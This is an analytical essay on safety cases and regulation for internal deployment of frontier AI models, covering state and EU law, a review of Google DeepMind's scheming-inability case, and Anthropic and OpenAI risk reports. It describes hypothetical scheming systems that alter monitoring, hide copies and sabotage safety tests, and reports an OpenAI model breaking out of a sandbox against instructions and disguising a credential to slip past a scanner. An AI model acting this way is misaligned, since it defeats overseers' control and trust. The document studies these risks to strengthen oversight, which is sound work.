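*Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) identifies three differences between internal and external deployment: how the company configures the system, what access people have to it, and what they use it for.

A model released to the public normally has refusal training, content filters and usage restrictions. Inside the company, researchers often use a "helpful-only" version, which complies with any request. Anthropic used one in a trial that measured how much Mythos Preview helps people with virology protocols. A safety argument for public release that relies on refusals would not apply to a helpful-only version. The company may also give an internal model permissions that no customer gets, such as writing to experimental research code or starting training runs.

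Access also differs. Customers use a model through an interface that limits and logs what they do, while some employees can rewrite its system prompt or connect it to new tools. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) points out that an employee who controlled the system prompt could instruct the model to always act in that employee's interest. It mentions a related case involving a public chatbot, xAI's Grok 3, whose system prompt reportedly included at one point an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Other AI systems can also be users of an internal model, as when one agent decides which others to start.

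The third difference is the work the model does. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that Claude plays a "very active role in designing the next Claude". Suppose an agent filters the training data for the next model and wrongly removes examples that teach caution about drug doses. This mistake could affect every hospital that later uses the new model, whereas a wrong discharge letter harms one patient. The release argument for the current model wouldn't cover this mistake, because customers can't edit the next model's training data.

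These differences also make the system boundary harder to draw. Kwon and Casper note that an internal agent may call other AI systems, change code that those systems depend on, and start training runs that alter how later systems behave. The agent's own work may therefore make the developer's description of the system outdated within days.

### Loss of control and hidden power

Stix and colleagues concentrate on two ways internal use could cause harm. People could lose control of AI systems that do AI research, or someone could gain a great deal of power without outsiders noticing.

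Loss of control could begin with an ordinary business decision. A company uses an AI system to speed up its research, builds a better system with its help, puts the better one to work and repeats the process. Each replacement leaves the staff less time for testing. To give a sense of the speed, Stix and colleagues assume that better algorithms currently make training three times as efficient each year, and that AI researchers would raise this to nine times. The time *t*, in years, needed to make what used to be a year's progress is then given by

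> 9ᵗ = 3, so *t* = ½

A year's progress would take six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but by their own arithmetic, research becomes only twice as fast. If it became three times as fast, efficiency would rise 27-fold in a year (3³) and the same progress would take four months. Either way, they are assuming the speed-up, not forecasting it.

The danger is greater if the system is scheming. In one hypothetical example, a company tells an AI system to improve AI research. It does well, so the company gives it more computing power and freedom. Ethics reviews and objections from staff slow it down, and whenever it quietly gets around one of them, its results improve and training rewards the behaviour. Over time it learns to gather resources and avoid oversight, because both help with almost any task. It might eventually alter the monitoring software, hide copies of itself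 or sabotage research that could expose it.

The second harm can occur even if the system is aligned. An executive and a few trusted researchers could use a model far ahead of anything public to gain economic or political power or, in the extreme case, to stage a coup. If the progress came from better software, the company would not need to build new data centres, so outsiders might see no sign of it.

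Stix and colleagues call their account of internal systems speculative because companies disclose little about them. Some of the early steps in that account have become more plausible since they wrote it in April 2025. Kwon and Casper cite Amodei's report that AI generated about 90 per cent of Anthropic's internal code. But a system that writes code under instruction does far less than one that directs the research. Delaney and colleagues describe harms that can be predicted with fewer assumptions, such as an employee using an internal model for a cyberattack or helping someone steal the weights.

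The company writes the safety case, and its leaders often approve it. Internal review therefore offers little protection if those leaders are the people who might abuse the model to gain hidden power. Someone outside the company also has to be able to read the argument.

### Few users, all of them employees

There are good reasons to set less demanding requirements for internal use. The users are few, the company knows who they are, and they could lose their jobs for misusing the model. The company can check their backgrounds, log what they do and withdraw the model without cutting off customers. Kwon and Casper accept that this control lets companies tolerate weaker safeguards in exchange for better performance.

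How much the small number of users helps depends on what the company removes in return. Suppose a public model has 10 million users, one in 10,000 of them wants to cause serious harm, and safeguards stop 99.99 per cent of those who try. On average, 0.1 attackers succeed:

> 10,000,000 × 1/10,000 × 1/10,000 = 0.1

Now suppose 5,000 employees can use a helpful-only version, and each has only a one in 50,000 chance of being malicious. If nothing stops an attacker, the expected number is again 0.1. These invented figures show how the loss of safeguards can cancel the advantage of far fewer and more trustworthy users. Monitoring would lower the internal figure. If the danger is that the model itself misbehaves, however, the employees' trustworthiness matters much less than what they let the model do.

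Developers also find problems through early internal use. OpenAI kept Voice Engine, a speech model, inside the company for more than a year and used it for safety research and to plan safeguards, an approach that Stix and colleagues commend. A developer that had to complete a full safety case before anyone used a model would lack some of the evidence the case needs. But employees may already rely on a model when its faults appear. A sensible compromise is to begin with a few people and few permissions, which requires a much smaller safety argument. Anthropic set aside 24 hours for alignment tests before it made Mythos Preview widely available to staff. That is probably enough time to run existing tests, but not to investigate a surprising result.

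In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) focus on whether a model does "privileged tasks" rather than on whether its deployment is internal. Privileged tasks materially shape the developer's research or infrastructure, such as generating training data or evaluating other models. For most risks, they argue, it makes no difference whether the public can use the model too.

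Whether a developer needs a separate safety argument for internal deployment depends more on how the model is used internally than on whether it has been released. If a released model summarises meetings for the personnel department with its usual safeguards on, the release argument covers most of what could go wrong. The same model needs an argument of its own once it can change training code.

### A scope statement for one internal deployment

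"Internal deployment" can mean using a model to summarize meetings or to work on training code, so an author has to specify the use. Google DeepMind's safety case left the term undefined, while Anthropic and OpenAI have published reports describing some of their internal use.

Two 2026 proposals suggest what a scope statement should contain. Charnock and colleagues list questions for developers about a model's capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Delaney and colleagues borrow the categories of means, motive and opportunity from criminal investigation. They ask whether the model could cause harm and escape detection, whether it is inclined to do so, and whether its permissions and the company's controls would allow it. They ask the same questions about employees.

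Suppose a developer has released a model called M3 and wants its successor, M4, to help prepare the training data for M5. The developer claims that neither M4 nor anyone using it will sabotage M5's training or copy model weights out of the company. The developer and all details in the scope statement are invented.

| Entry | Scope of the claim | Evidence a reviewer would want |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | M4, checkpoint 12, with refusal training | Test scores beside those of the public M3, especially in coding and cyberattack |
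| Teams | 60 engineers who prepare training data, and no contractors | The number of people at each level of access, and how the company vets them |
| Tasks | Writing and testing code that filters data for M5, for up to four hours without human direction | Logs of what the engineers actually ask M4 to do |
| Permissions | Read the research code, write to a test copy, run experiments within a fixed computing budget | Attempts by testers to make M4 raise its own access |
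| Safeguards | Software logs every action, a second model looks for sabotage, and an engineer reviews every change before M5's training uses it | The share of planted sabotage that the monitor catches, and its rate of false alarms |
| Exclusions | Helpful-only versions, access to weights, starting other agents, testing M5 | Whether software blocks each of these or only a staff policy forbids it |
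| End date | 11 April 2027, 90 days after the start, or at once if the checkpoint or permissions change or a serious incident occurs | The name of the person who can switch M4 off |

Writing the entries down can show that a safeguard is unrealistic. If each engineer's copy of M4 proposes 40 changes a day and a careful review takes ten minutes, the team needs 400 hours of review a day, or nearly seven hours for each engineer. The company would have to accept fewer changes or admit that engineers review only some of them. Charnock and colleagues would prioritise four disclosures: the share of training changes that a human expert reviews, how internal models' capabilities differ from those of public models, which safeguards are in place, and which worrying behaviours the company monitors and how it would respond.

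M4 is good at coding, so the company can't claim that the model lacks the means for sabotage. Its safety argument rests mostly on M4 having little opportunity for it. Delaney and colleagues consider such arguments strongest when testers regularly attack the controls. Charnock and colleagues describe one such exercise, in which David Rein of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security and found several new weaknesses.

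Delaney and colleagues' guide doesn't cover honest mistakes, such as faulty code for a task beyond the model's ability. A safety case for M4 would have to cover them, since an accident could damage M5 just as badly. RobotCorp's team, for example, allocated a quarter of its risk target to mistakes.

The claim also needs a criterion. Delaney and colleagues propose that internal deployment should not pose meaningfully greater risk than publicly available AI systems and other tools. This works for an employee who asks for advice on weapons, because he could have asked a public model, but it works badly for sabotage, because no public system can write code for M5's training. For sabotage, it would be more informative to compare M4 with a human engineer who had the same permissions.

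Both proposals call for reports at least every three months, and sooner after an important change. Delaney and colleagues would give a developer 14 days to update its report once events have invalidated the previous safety case. That may be reasonable for a report to a regulator, but the scope statement for M4 expires immediately, because otherwise the agent could work for two weeks without a valid argument. Delaney and colleagues also treat a single new tool as a minor change that doesn't by itself make a system subject to reporting, but one new tool could give M4 direct access to M5's training code.

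Charnock and colleagues suggest publishing a summary and giving the sensitive details to regulators and trusted outside evaluators. They concede that outsiders may be unable to check a report without access to the models and the systems around them. Delaney and colleagues would put the section on employees in a confidential annex, because a description of how the company catches malicious insiders would help an insider avoid detection.

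### California and New York

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As Kwon and Casper explain, both define "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, so a company doesn't owe the public a transparency report for a model it uses only internally. Large developers have separate duties for internal use:

- Their published safety frameworks must explain how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from it, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.
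- They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before they deploy a model or "use it extensively internally".
- They must send the state confidential summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. SB 53 sets a three-month interval but allows another reasonable schedule, and National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines.

Kwon and Casper found that neither law defined "extensively". The word could refer to how long the company uses a model, how often it does so or how heavily it relies on the results, so it is unclear whether sixty engineers using M4 for 90 days would qualify. Kwon and Casper wrote in January 2026, before New York's governor signed the final text on 27 March, but Delaney and colleagues' guide from late April still attributes the phrase to both laws.

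The states also receive summaries rather than the underlying test results. A company could probably meet its quarterly duty without submitting anything as specific as the scope statement for M4. Kwon and Casper found no independent way for either state to verify what a company submits.

Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026) reports that New York opened a registration portal on 10 November and that large developers must register by 1 January. From then on, they must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Kwon and Casper note that the reports must indicate whether an incident involved internal use.

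The RAISE Act defines a large developer partly by revenue, which must have exceeded $500 million in the previous year, including affiliates. This could exclude the companies for which internal use matters most. Stix and colleagues infer that Safe Superintelligence, whose only planned product is a safe superintelligence, will probably keep every earlier system to itself. A company that sells nothing may have little revenue however capable its models are, and it would then not have to give New York summaries of internal risk. According to PYMNTS's *New York Proposes $3 Million Daily Fines for AI Safety Violations*, a proposed bill known as RAISE Act 2.0 would extend the law to any developer that had spent more than $1 billion on its models over three years. It would also require quarterly reports on research done by AI and annual outside audits.

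### "Own use" in the European Union

It is less clear whether the EU AI Act covers internal use at all. Pistillo (2025) still called this an open question in a May 2026 revision of *Internal Deployment in the AI Act*.

The argument that the EU AI Act covers internal deployment starts from its definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying an AI system "for own use" and so would seem to fit an internal agent. However, the provision on who must comply mentions general-purpose models only when a company places them on the market. Under recital 97, one of the Act's introductory paragraphs, a model counts as being on the market once its developer builds it into a system and puts that system into service. Since an internal agent combines a model with tools and permissions, Kwon and Casper conclude that the Act would cover most general-purpose models that companies use this way.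 Recital 97 also makes an exception for some purely internal processes, but not for models with systemic risk, which should always be subject to the relevant duties.

The Act exempts AI systems and models that a company develops and puts into service solely for scientific research and development. Kwon and Casper think this would cover a model that researchers train to misbehave so that they can study it. They don't think it should cover a system that speeds up the development of commercial models, so M4 would not be exempt if M5 is a product. A developer might reply that building M5 is itself scientific research, and Kwon and Casper acknowledge that the key boundaries are untested.

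Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a company puts a system into service. It is hard to apply when testing gradually turns into use. If engineers try M4 for a week, find it helpful and keep using it, there may be no clear day when the exemption ended.

The voluntary Code of Practice is more explicit. Delaney and colleagues point out that it defines "use" to include the developer's own use, and that signatories must describe how a model helps to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. But that description goes in a detailed report due when the company places the model on the market. Kwon and Casper conclude that for a model used only internally, European regulators would mainly receive the company's general safety framework and reports of serious incidents. Regulators could learn how the company manages internal risk in principle without finding out that M4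 exists.

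## An external review of Google DeepMind's safety case

Regulators may never see a company's argument for internal use, but Google DeepMind published one in May 2025. In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness*, Phuong and colleagues argued that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm inside the company by scheming. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), some of whom also worked on the RobotCorp trial, examined that argument in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. Many of their objections concern what the top-level claim covers.

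### Two missing abilities

Google DeepMind claims that a "model X" in a "deployment Y" "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned", meaning even if its aims differed from those its developers intended. The inability argument for this has two premises:

1. To cause severe harm, a misaligned model would need both top human-level stealth and at least basic situational awareness.
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these.

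Stealth is the ability to get around basic oversight, and situational awareness is the ability to work out relevant facts about the deployment and use them. Phuong and colleagues set the threshold for stealth by comparing the model with employees. They reasoned that oversight has historically stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging a company, so an AI system under similar oversight would have to be as stealthy as those people to succeed.

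The evidence for the second premise comes from two sets of tests. In the stealth tests, the model had to achieve a devious goal without raising suspicion. In the awareness tests, it had to notice something about its own set-up and change it, for example by turning off a swear-word filter to write an angry email. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) reports that the model solved 2 of the 5 stealth tests and 2 of the 11 awareness tests. It failed all 50 trials on each of eight awareness tests, which by the 3/*n* rule still allows a true success rate of up to about 6 per cent on each. On two of the stealth tests, it did about as well as people.

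The argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities, but the reviewers would prefer Google DeepMind to show that it lacks both, because the evidence for each could fail for the same reason. If the developer is 80 per cent sure that the model lacks each ability, and the two judgements are independent, it can be 96 per cent sure that the model lacks at least one. But a model that deliberately did badly on tests would make both sets of results unreliable, and the figure could then be as low as 80 per cent.

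### How the reviewers worked

The six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the review for three months, roughly four person-months in total. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by Bloomfield and Rushby that aims for enough confidence that no credible doubt could still change the conclusion. Each reviewer first read the case alone and wrote down doubts, so that the group would not settle on one view too early. The group then modelled the system, worked out how it could cause harm, searched for defeaters and wrote three "counter-cases", which are arguments that the safety case does not justify its conclusion. Throughout, the reviewers tried to show that the system was unsafe, because people who write a safety case tend to look for evidence that supports it.

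The reviewers had little contact with Google DeepMind, which clarified the top-level claim before the project started and had a chance to comment on a draft near the end.

The project's favourable conclusions about its method and about external review deserve some caution, because Bloomfield helped to invent the method and one aim of the project was to find out whether external review is worthwhile. The findings about scope depend much less on the method, since anyone can compare them with the published claim.

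The reviewers judged the case by the standards of a deployment decision, but they could not tell whether Google DeepMind had used it to make one or meant it as research. The model card uses the test results to conclude that the model had not reached the company's critical levels for deceptive alignment. But the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* calls the company's misalignment levels exploratory and attaches no explicit criteria for accepting risk to them. Gaps that would be normal in a research paper are serious if managers relied on the case to deploy the model.

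### The language model or everything around it

"Model X" could mean the weights alone or the weights together with the scaffold, memory, tools and safeguards. The reviewers wrote their own description of a realistic internal system so that they had something to review. The system has eleven components, including a memory store, monitors and the people who approve the work. The reviewers say Google DeepMind tested only the language model.

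This weakens the second premise, because the other components can supply an ability that the language model lacks. Suppose the model fails a test because it never finds out which files it is allowed to change. In real use, the system prompt may list those files, or the agent may have saved a note about them the week before. Most of the tests ran in a single session, so they could not detect awareness that builds up over many sessions. They were also less varied than their number suggests, since nine of the eleven awareness tests required the model to realise that it had to edit a configuration file. The reviewers concluded that the results are moderate evidence that the model fails at tasks like these, but only weak evidence that it lacks the abilities that matter in deployment.

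Google DeepMind could avoid the problem by limiting its claim to the language model as tested, but that claim would not cover a coding agent, which needs tools.

Even the model's name is ambiguous, because the Google DeepMind card covers both a March and a May version of Gemini 2.5 Pro. The company ran the stealth and awareness tests on the March version and inferred that the May version was unlikely to reach the critical levels. This inference is reasonable if the update was small, but a safety case for the May version would have to justify it.

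### Severe harm without a threshold

Phuong and colleagues did not define "severe harm". In a separate paper from April 2025, Google DeepMind researchers described severe harms as incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity" and left the exact threshold to society. The reviewers replied that, until society agrees on a threshold, the developer has to say what scale of harm its safety case covers. They set their own threshold at a single incident that causes more than $1 billion in losses, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based it on New York's RAISE Act and British government guidance about security risks.

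Because the case sets no threshold for severe harm, Google DeepMind could say that a $300 million outage caused by an internal agent did not qualify, and a critic could say that it did. The reviewers also ask why the case offers no assurance about smaller harms.

The likelihood is just as vague. The claim uses the words "could not", but the paper's abstract uses "almost certainly incapable", which might mean a risk of one in a hundred or one in a million.

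### One team or 185,000 employees

The safety case is about internal deployment, but the reviewers could not tell whether "internal" meant within Google DeepMind or across all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees. Google's staff maintain Search, Gmail, Maps and Android, which has 3.8 billion users by the reviewers' figures. Phuong and colleagues also did not specify which teams would use the model, for what purpose, or what it could access.

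Whether the claim is true may depend on which reading of "internal deployment" is meant. The model has few ways to cause a billion dollars of damage if fifty researchers use it to plot experimental results, but many more if an engineer uses it to prepare Android updates. Limiting use to Google DeepMind would not settle the question, because the barriers between Google DeepMind and the rest of Google may be weaker than those between Google and the internet.

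The missing description matters even more because the argument relies on oversight. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind had deliberately worded the claim broadly, assuming that oversight would prevent severe harm whether or not the model was scheming. If so, the argument is partly about control, although Google DeepMind presents it as an inability argument. An outsider would need to know who checks the model's work, how much of it they check and who can switch the model off, but the paper describes none of this.

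Phuong and colleagues themselves listed several reasons why oversight of AI might be weaker than oversight of people. An AI system can act faster than its overseers, it may produce too much code for them to review, and commercial pressure may lead a company to review less. The reviewers object that Phuong and colleagues neither resolved these doubts nor explained why the remaining risk was acceptable.

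### Great harm without stealth

The comparison with employees works only if people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. The reviewers found no threat modelling or case studies in the paper to support this assumption, and they offer two counter-examples.

The reviewers cite an estimate that the faulty CrowdStrike update of July 2024 cost $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. On 1 August 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders to the market within 45 minutes, and the firm lost more than $460 million. Neither failure required anyone to hide anything, because staff at both companies had access to a system through which one bad change could do enormous damage, and the usual checks failed to stop it.

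Knight Capital's loss is less than half of the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, so only CrowdStrike meets it, but one example is enough to refute a claim that people "cannot" cause severe harm.

A defender of the case could reply that these were accidents, whereas a scheming model would have to choose a harmful change and get it approved. The reply has some force, since very few of the many software changes companies make end in disaster, and the CrowdStrike outage does not show that anyone could cause one at will. But CrowdStrike's checks failed when nobody was trying to defeat them. A model that did try would presumably need some stealth, but not necessarily as much as the most skilled human saboteur. Showing that Gemini 2.5 Pro is below that level is therefore not enough. The argument then depends on the awareness tests, and the surrounding software may supply the awareness that the model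 lacks.

### Threats in combination

Google DeepMind assesses misuse, the automation of AI research and misalignment separately. The reviewers could not tell whether the safety case was meant to cover combinations of these, such as a malicious employee working with a scheming model. The employee would know how the company monitors its agents and have his own permissions, so the two together might have both abilities even if the model alone had neither.

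It was also unclear whether the case covered mistakes. In one of the reviewers' scenarios, a coding agent changes the settings of a system close to live services, and an engineer approves the change without noticing that it makes an outage more likely. When traffic next rises, the failure spreads to airlines and hospitals that use Google's cloud. The agent needs coding ability for this but not stealth or situational awareness, so the two sets of tests provide no evidence about the risk. The reviewers consider the scenario moderately plausible unless the company adds further defences.

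The top-level claim has no exception for either threat. A manager who read only that claim would think the company had ruled out every kind of severe harm, although the argument below it deals only with scheming.

### Four months and no trigger

According to the reviewers, Phuong and colleagues expected their conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months, but gave no measurable condition that would invalidate it sooner. Google DeepMind was working to improve its models' planning and understanding of their surroundings, because customers want capable agents. Both abilities also help with stealth or situational awareness, so the company's ordinary product work could undermine the safety case before anyone reviewed it again.

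Google DeepMind's practice was somewhat better than its safety case. The company sets warning levels well below its critical levels, tests at regular intervals, and tests again when a model seems exceptionally capable. It also tested a later model, Deep Think. The *Gemini 2.5 Deep Think Model Card* (2025) reports that in August 2025 the model solved 3 of the 11 awareness tests and 1 of 4 stealth tests. The company left out a fifth stealth test because earlier models had already solved it. If that test is counted as solved, Deep Think's stealth score is 2 of 5, the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

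These totals suggest that the four-month forecast held, but the individual stealth results are less reassuring. Deep Think came close to human performance on "Cover Your Tracks", one of only two stealth tests that the reviewers thought meaningfully supported the safety case. It matched human performance on another test where Gemini 2.5 Pro had rarely succeeded. A trigger based only on the number of tests solved would not have fired for either change.

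For the more recent Gemini 4 Argon, Google DeepMind describes software that monitors the model's reasoning and actions for misalignment and stops it when necessary. The company therefore no longer appears to rely on inability alone.

### Credit and missing information

The reviewers call the case an excellent example to work on. Google DeepMind made a clear claim that avoids the harder task of proving that the model's aims are good, set out the argument step by step, and published its tests and several of its own doubts. The reviewers found the case unusually explicit compared with most public justifications for releasing a leading model. They consider its gaps typical of the field, and they could find them only because Google DeepMind had published the argument.

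The reviewers could not know what Google DeepMind had kept private. The company may have a hazard log, a full description of the system and numerical risk targets, and there can be good security reasons for withholding some of these. The reviewers recommend that developers at least disclose that such material exists, explain its role in the argument and show it to trusted outsiders. They spent much of their time reconstructing what was missing. With closer contact with the company, they might instead have sent the case back after the first few weeks and asked for the missing material.

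The review records Google DeepMind's early clarifications but no reply to its findings. It is a first response to a published argument, and the company might be able to answer some of the objections with documents it already has.

### The claim with every blank filled

The following version of the top-level claim is illustrative, and Google DeepMind has not made it. The agent, numbers and dates are invented, except for the threshold for harm, which follows the reviewers' definition.

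> The system is a coding agent that combines the March version of Gemini 2.5 Pro with a listed scaffold, memory, set of tools and monitor (S). The chance that anything it does between 1 June and 30 September 2025 (T) causes severe harm by scheming, alone or with an employee's help (P), is less than 1 in 10,000 (K). Severe harm means a single incident that costs more than $1 billion, kills more than 100 people or injures more than 1,000. The claim applies while 200 Google DeepMind researchers use the agent for experimental code, an engineer reviews every change, and the agent cannot alter Google's products or the software that tests and monitors other models (E). The claim lapses early if the agent, its permissions or its users change, or if a model built from it scores higher on any stealth or awareness test.

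The published tests could not support this claim. Fifty failed trials cannot establish a chance as low as 1 in 10,000, and the tests did not include the listed scaffold or memory. Most of the support would have to come from the limits on access, because an agent that cannot alter Google's products cannot cause an outage like CrowdStrike's by changing them, however stealthy it is. A reviewer would therefore want to see testers try to break through those limits, and to see records showing that the researchers use the agent only for experimental code.

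The period covers the agent's actions, even if the harm they cause occurs later. The reviewers describe how a model could quietly weaken the safety tests that its developer will later use on a more capable successor, which then causes the harm. A claim that covered only harm occurring by 30 September would still be true if an agent sabotaged those tests in August and the successor caused a disaster the following spring.

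## Safety arguments that developers have published for internal use and training

Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic has written about its own use of its models. It released a pilot report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4 in October 2025 (Anthropic, 2025) and published further risk reports in 2026. METR, whose researcher attacked Anthropic's internal monitoring, reviewed several of these reports. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) assesses the pilot, and METR (2026) assesses a later argument about AI that automates research.

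OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused and restarted one internal deployment. The company's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposes what a developer should document before a training run continues.

The table compares the main claim or rule in each of these documents with the one in Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. R&D stands for research and development.

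| Question | Anthropic, pilot report, 2025 | Anthropic, automated R&D, February 2026 | Google DeepMind, framework, September 2025 | OpenAI, July 2026 | OpenAI, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which system? | Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and some future models | Claude Opus 4.6 and any less capable Anthropic model | Any model that reaches a critical level for automating AI research | One unnamed model built for long tasks, with new safeguards | A leading model during reinforcement learning |
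| Which users and tasks? | Internal and external use | R&D in any domain | Large-scale internal use | Limited internal use on open-ended problems | Training tasks, before anyone uses the model for work |
| Which permissions? | No limit in the main claim | No limit in the main claim | Left to each safety case | A restricted computing environment | A restricted computing environment |
| What is excluded? | Misuse by people | Risks unrelated to automated R&D | Small-scale internal use | Public access | Internal and external deployment |
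| For how long? | No end date in the main claim | No end date in the main claim | Left to each safety case | No end date, but OpenAI can pause access | One training run |
| Who checks it? | An internal team and METR | METR | A governance body inside the company | No outside reviewer named | Several senior managers, each with a veto |

None of these claims or rules includes a numerical limit on risk, and Anthropic's "very low" is as vague as Google DeepMind's "almost certainly incapable".

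### What Anthropic's reports cover

The pilot's main claim is about actions a misaligned model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The word "later" means the claim also covers delayed harm, such as the sabotaged safety tests the Gemini reviewers described.

The pilot described in Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, took six months, drew on information from hundreds of people and produced about 60 pages, organised around nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Working with a real deployment exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

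The report was a practice run, as Anthropic had already determined that Opus 4 did not reach the capability threshold at which its policy would require a safety argument. Anthropic stopped collecting evidence on 20 August 2025 and finalised the report on 26 October, 67 days later, when both models were already in use. A report finished at that stage can help the company judge whether its current use is acceptable, but it comes too late to inform the decision to start using the models.

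The title page of *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) names only Opus 4, while the report refers to the models Anthropic had deployed as of summer 2025, and METR describes the argument as covering Opus 4 and 4.1. A reader could not tell from these descriptions whether the report covered a smaller Claude model that Anthropic's staff used that summer.

Anthropic also extended the pilot's conclusion to future models within a specified scope. Its February 2026 argument extends to weaker models instead, covering Opus 4.6 "or a less capable Anthropic model". This saves the company from writing a new argument for every release, and it is reasonable to the extent that the argument depends on what the model can't do. If Opus 4.6 can't automate a dangerous research project, a weaker model presumably can't either.

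The extension works less well for evidence about a model's aims. A weaker model with badly designed training could be more misaligned than a stronger one, and a developer can't assume that aims improve from one version to the next. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra partly because it was less honest with users than GPT-6 Astra about what it had and hadn't done.

### An inability argument in a supporting role

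Bowman reports that current models could already "do a lot of quite scary things" if nobody monitored them, and that the usual approach, with its separate pillars of capability, alignment and control, proved inadequate for them. The contents page of Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 shows one way to combine the pillars. It lists these claims, among others:

- Prior expectations: experience with earlier models and the incentives in training make dangerous aims unlikely.
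- Alignment assessment: tests before deployment found no dangerous, coherent misaligned goals.
- Inability to undermine the assessment: the model is too unreliable on complex tasks to have faked the results.

Google DeepMind argued that Gemini could not cause severe harm because it lacked the necessary capabilities. Anthropic makes the same kind of argument here for a much narrower claim, that the test results are believable.

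A calculation with invented figures shows how much depends on it. Suppose prior experience suggests a 1 per cent chance that the model has dangerous aims. A well-meaning model always passes the alignment tests, and a dangerous one passes with probability *q*. Once the model has passed, the chance that it is dangerous is

> 0.01*q* / (0.01*q* + 0.99)

If a developer puts the chance that a model is dangerous at 1 per cent before testing, and a dangerous model would pass the tests only 5 per cent of the time, a pass lowers that chance to about 0.05 per cent. If a dangerous model could always pass by hiding its aims, the chance stays at 1 per cent. The developer must then rely on its prior expectations, which come from older and weaker models.

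The supporting claim therefore weakens as models become better at complex tasks and at recognising when they are being tested. These improvements could undermine the argument even if the alignment results stay the same.

### METR's access and its limits

The reviewers of the Gemini case worked mostly from published text, whereas METR, for the pilot, received redacted and unredacted drafts and other internal material. It also asked follow-up questions. METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk estimate but had doubts about parts of the reasoning and evidence.

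METR received five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version of the Opus 4.6 sabotage report. METR (2026) reports that Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions and shared a draft of its internal review. METR could compare this material with its own measurements, including how long a task Opus 4.6 can complete and how often recent Claude models cheat.

METR assessed two versions of that report, dated 11 February and 3 March, and expected Anthropic to bring the public text into line with the later one. It also reviewed two versions of the February argument about automated R&D, and recommends that readers use its review of the text as first received. This is useful because a reader who saw only the revised argument and a favourable review of it would not learn what the reviewer had found in the original. METR's appendices list the differences between its two reviews.

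METR has also said that its practices would not withstand a developer that tried to game the review. Anthropic chose much of the evidence, although METR chose its own questions. If a company left out an embarrassing incident, an outside reviewer might have no reason to ask about it.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has been in force since February 2026 and relies partly on regular Risk Reports of this kind, which at least allow a reviewer to check whether the previous report's assumptions still hold.

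### Commitments that depend on scale

Google DeepMind published its Gemini argument in May 2025, before its framework required one for internal use. The September 2025 version requires a safety case before large-scale internal deployment of a model that has reached a critical level for automating AI research. A governance body inside the company must find the case adequate before deployment.

This rule applies to the decision to begin deployment, whereas the pilot's timing did not allow it to address that decision. But a deployment's size is an imperfect guide to its risk. The risk depends more on what employees let the model change, so a safety case written under the rule would still need to specify those permissions.

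OpenAI makes a narrower commitment in one of its policy documents, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers models the company has released and, "in some cases", models it uses internally. For internal use, the framework covers only the risk that a model gets around oversight. That wording would not cover an employee who used an internal model for a cyberattack, although other OpenAI rules might.

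### A pause and a restart at OpenAI

The model described in OpenAI's July 2026 post can work alone for very long periods, and it had already disproved a well-known conjecture in geometry. OpenAI gave it to staff for limited, monitored use. It then behaved in ways that pre-deployment tests had not revealed.

In one internal evaluation, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only on the company's Slack, but the contest's instructions were to publish them publicly on GitHub. The model followed the contest's instructions. It was running in a sandbox, an isolated environment that should have blocked the upload. Earlier models had given up at this point, but this one spent about an hour looking for a gap and found one.

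OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other contestants had seen it and used its method in a series of record-breaking entries. This did no apparent harm, but it shows that switching a model off may not undo what the model has already done. A safety argument that relies on withdrawing a model has to take this into account.

In another case, the model disguised a login credential so that an automated scanner would not block it, and openly wrote that it was doing so. Each step might have looked acceptable to a monitor that examined actions one at a time. OpenAI paused access and made several changes:

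- It built new tests from the incidents.
- It trained the model further, partly because the model had become worse at remembering its instructions during long sessions.
- It introduced monitoring that follows a whole session and can interrupt it.
- It gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

The system that OpenAI restarted therefore had different weights and safeguards from the one it had paused. OpenAI tested it by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. It reports that the new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions and that those they missed were of low severity, but it gives no figures.

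Replays of old incidents are good evidence that the developer has fixed known problems, but weaker evidence about new ones. Even if the set had contained 20 independent situations and the safeguards had caught every misaligned action, the true miss rate in similar situations could still be about 14 per cent. OpenAI also warns that the model may not attempt the same misbehaviour again in the same situation.

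The term "severity" also needs a definition. One of the low-severity misses was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on one machine, but it timed out before taking effect. The miss was trivial if OpenAI measures severity by the result, but another reviewer might disagree with the low rating if severity depends on what the model tried to do.

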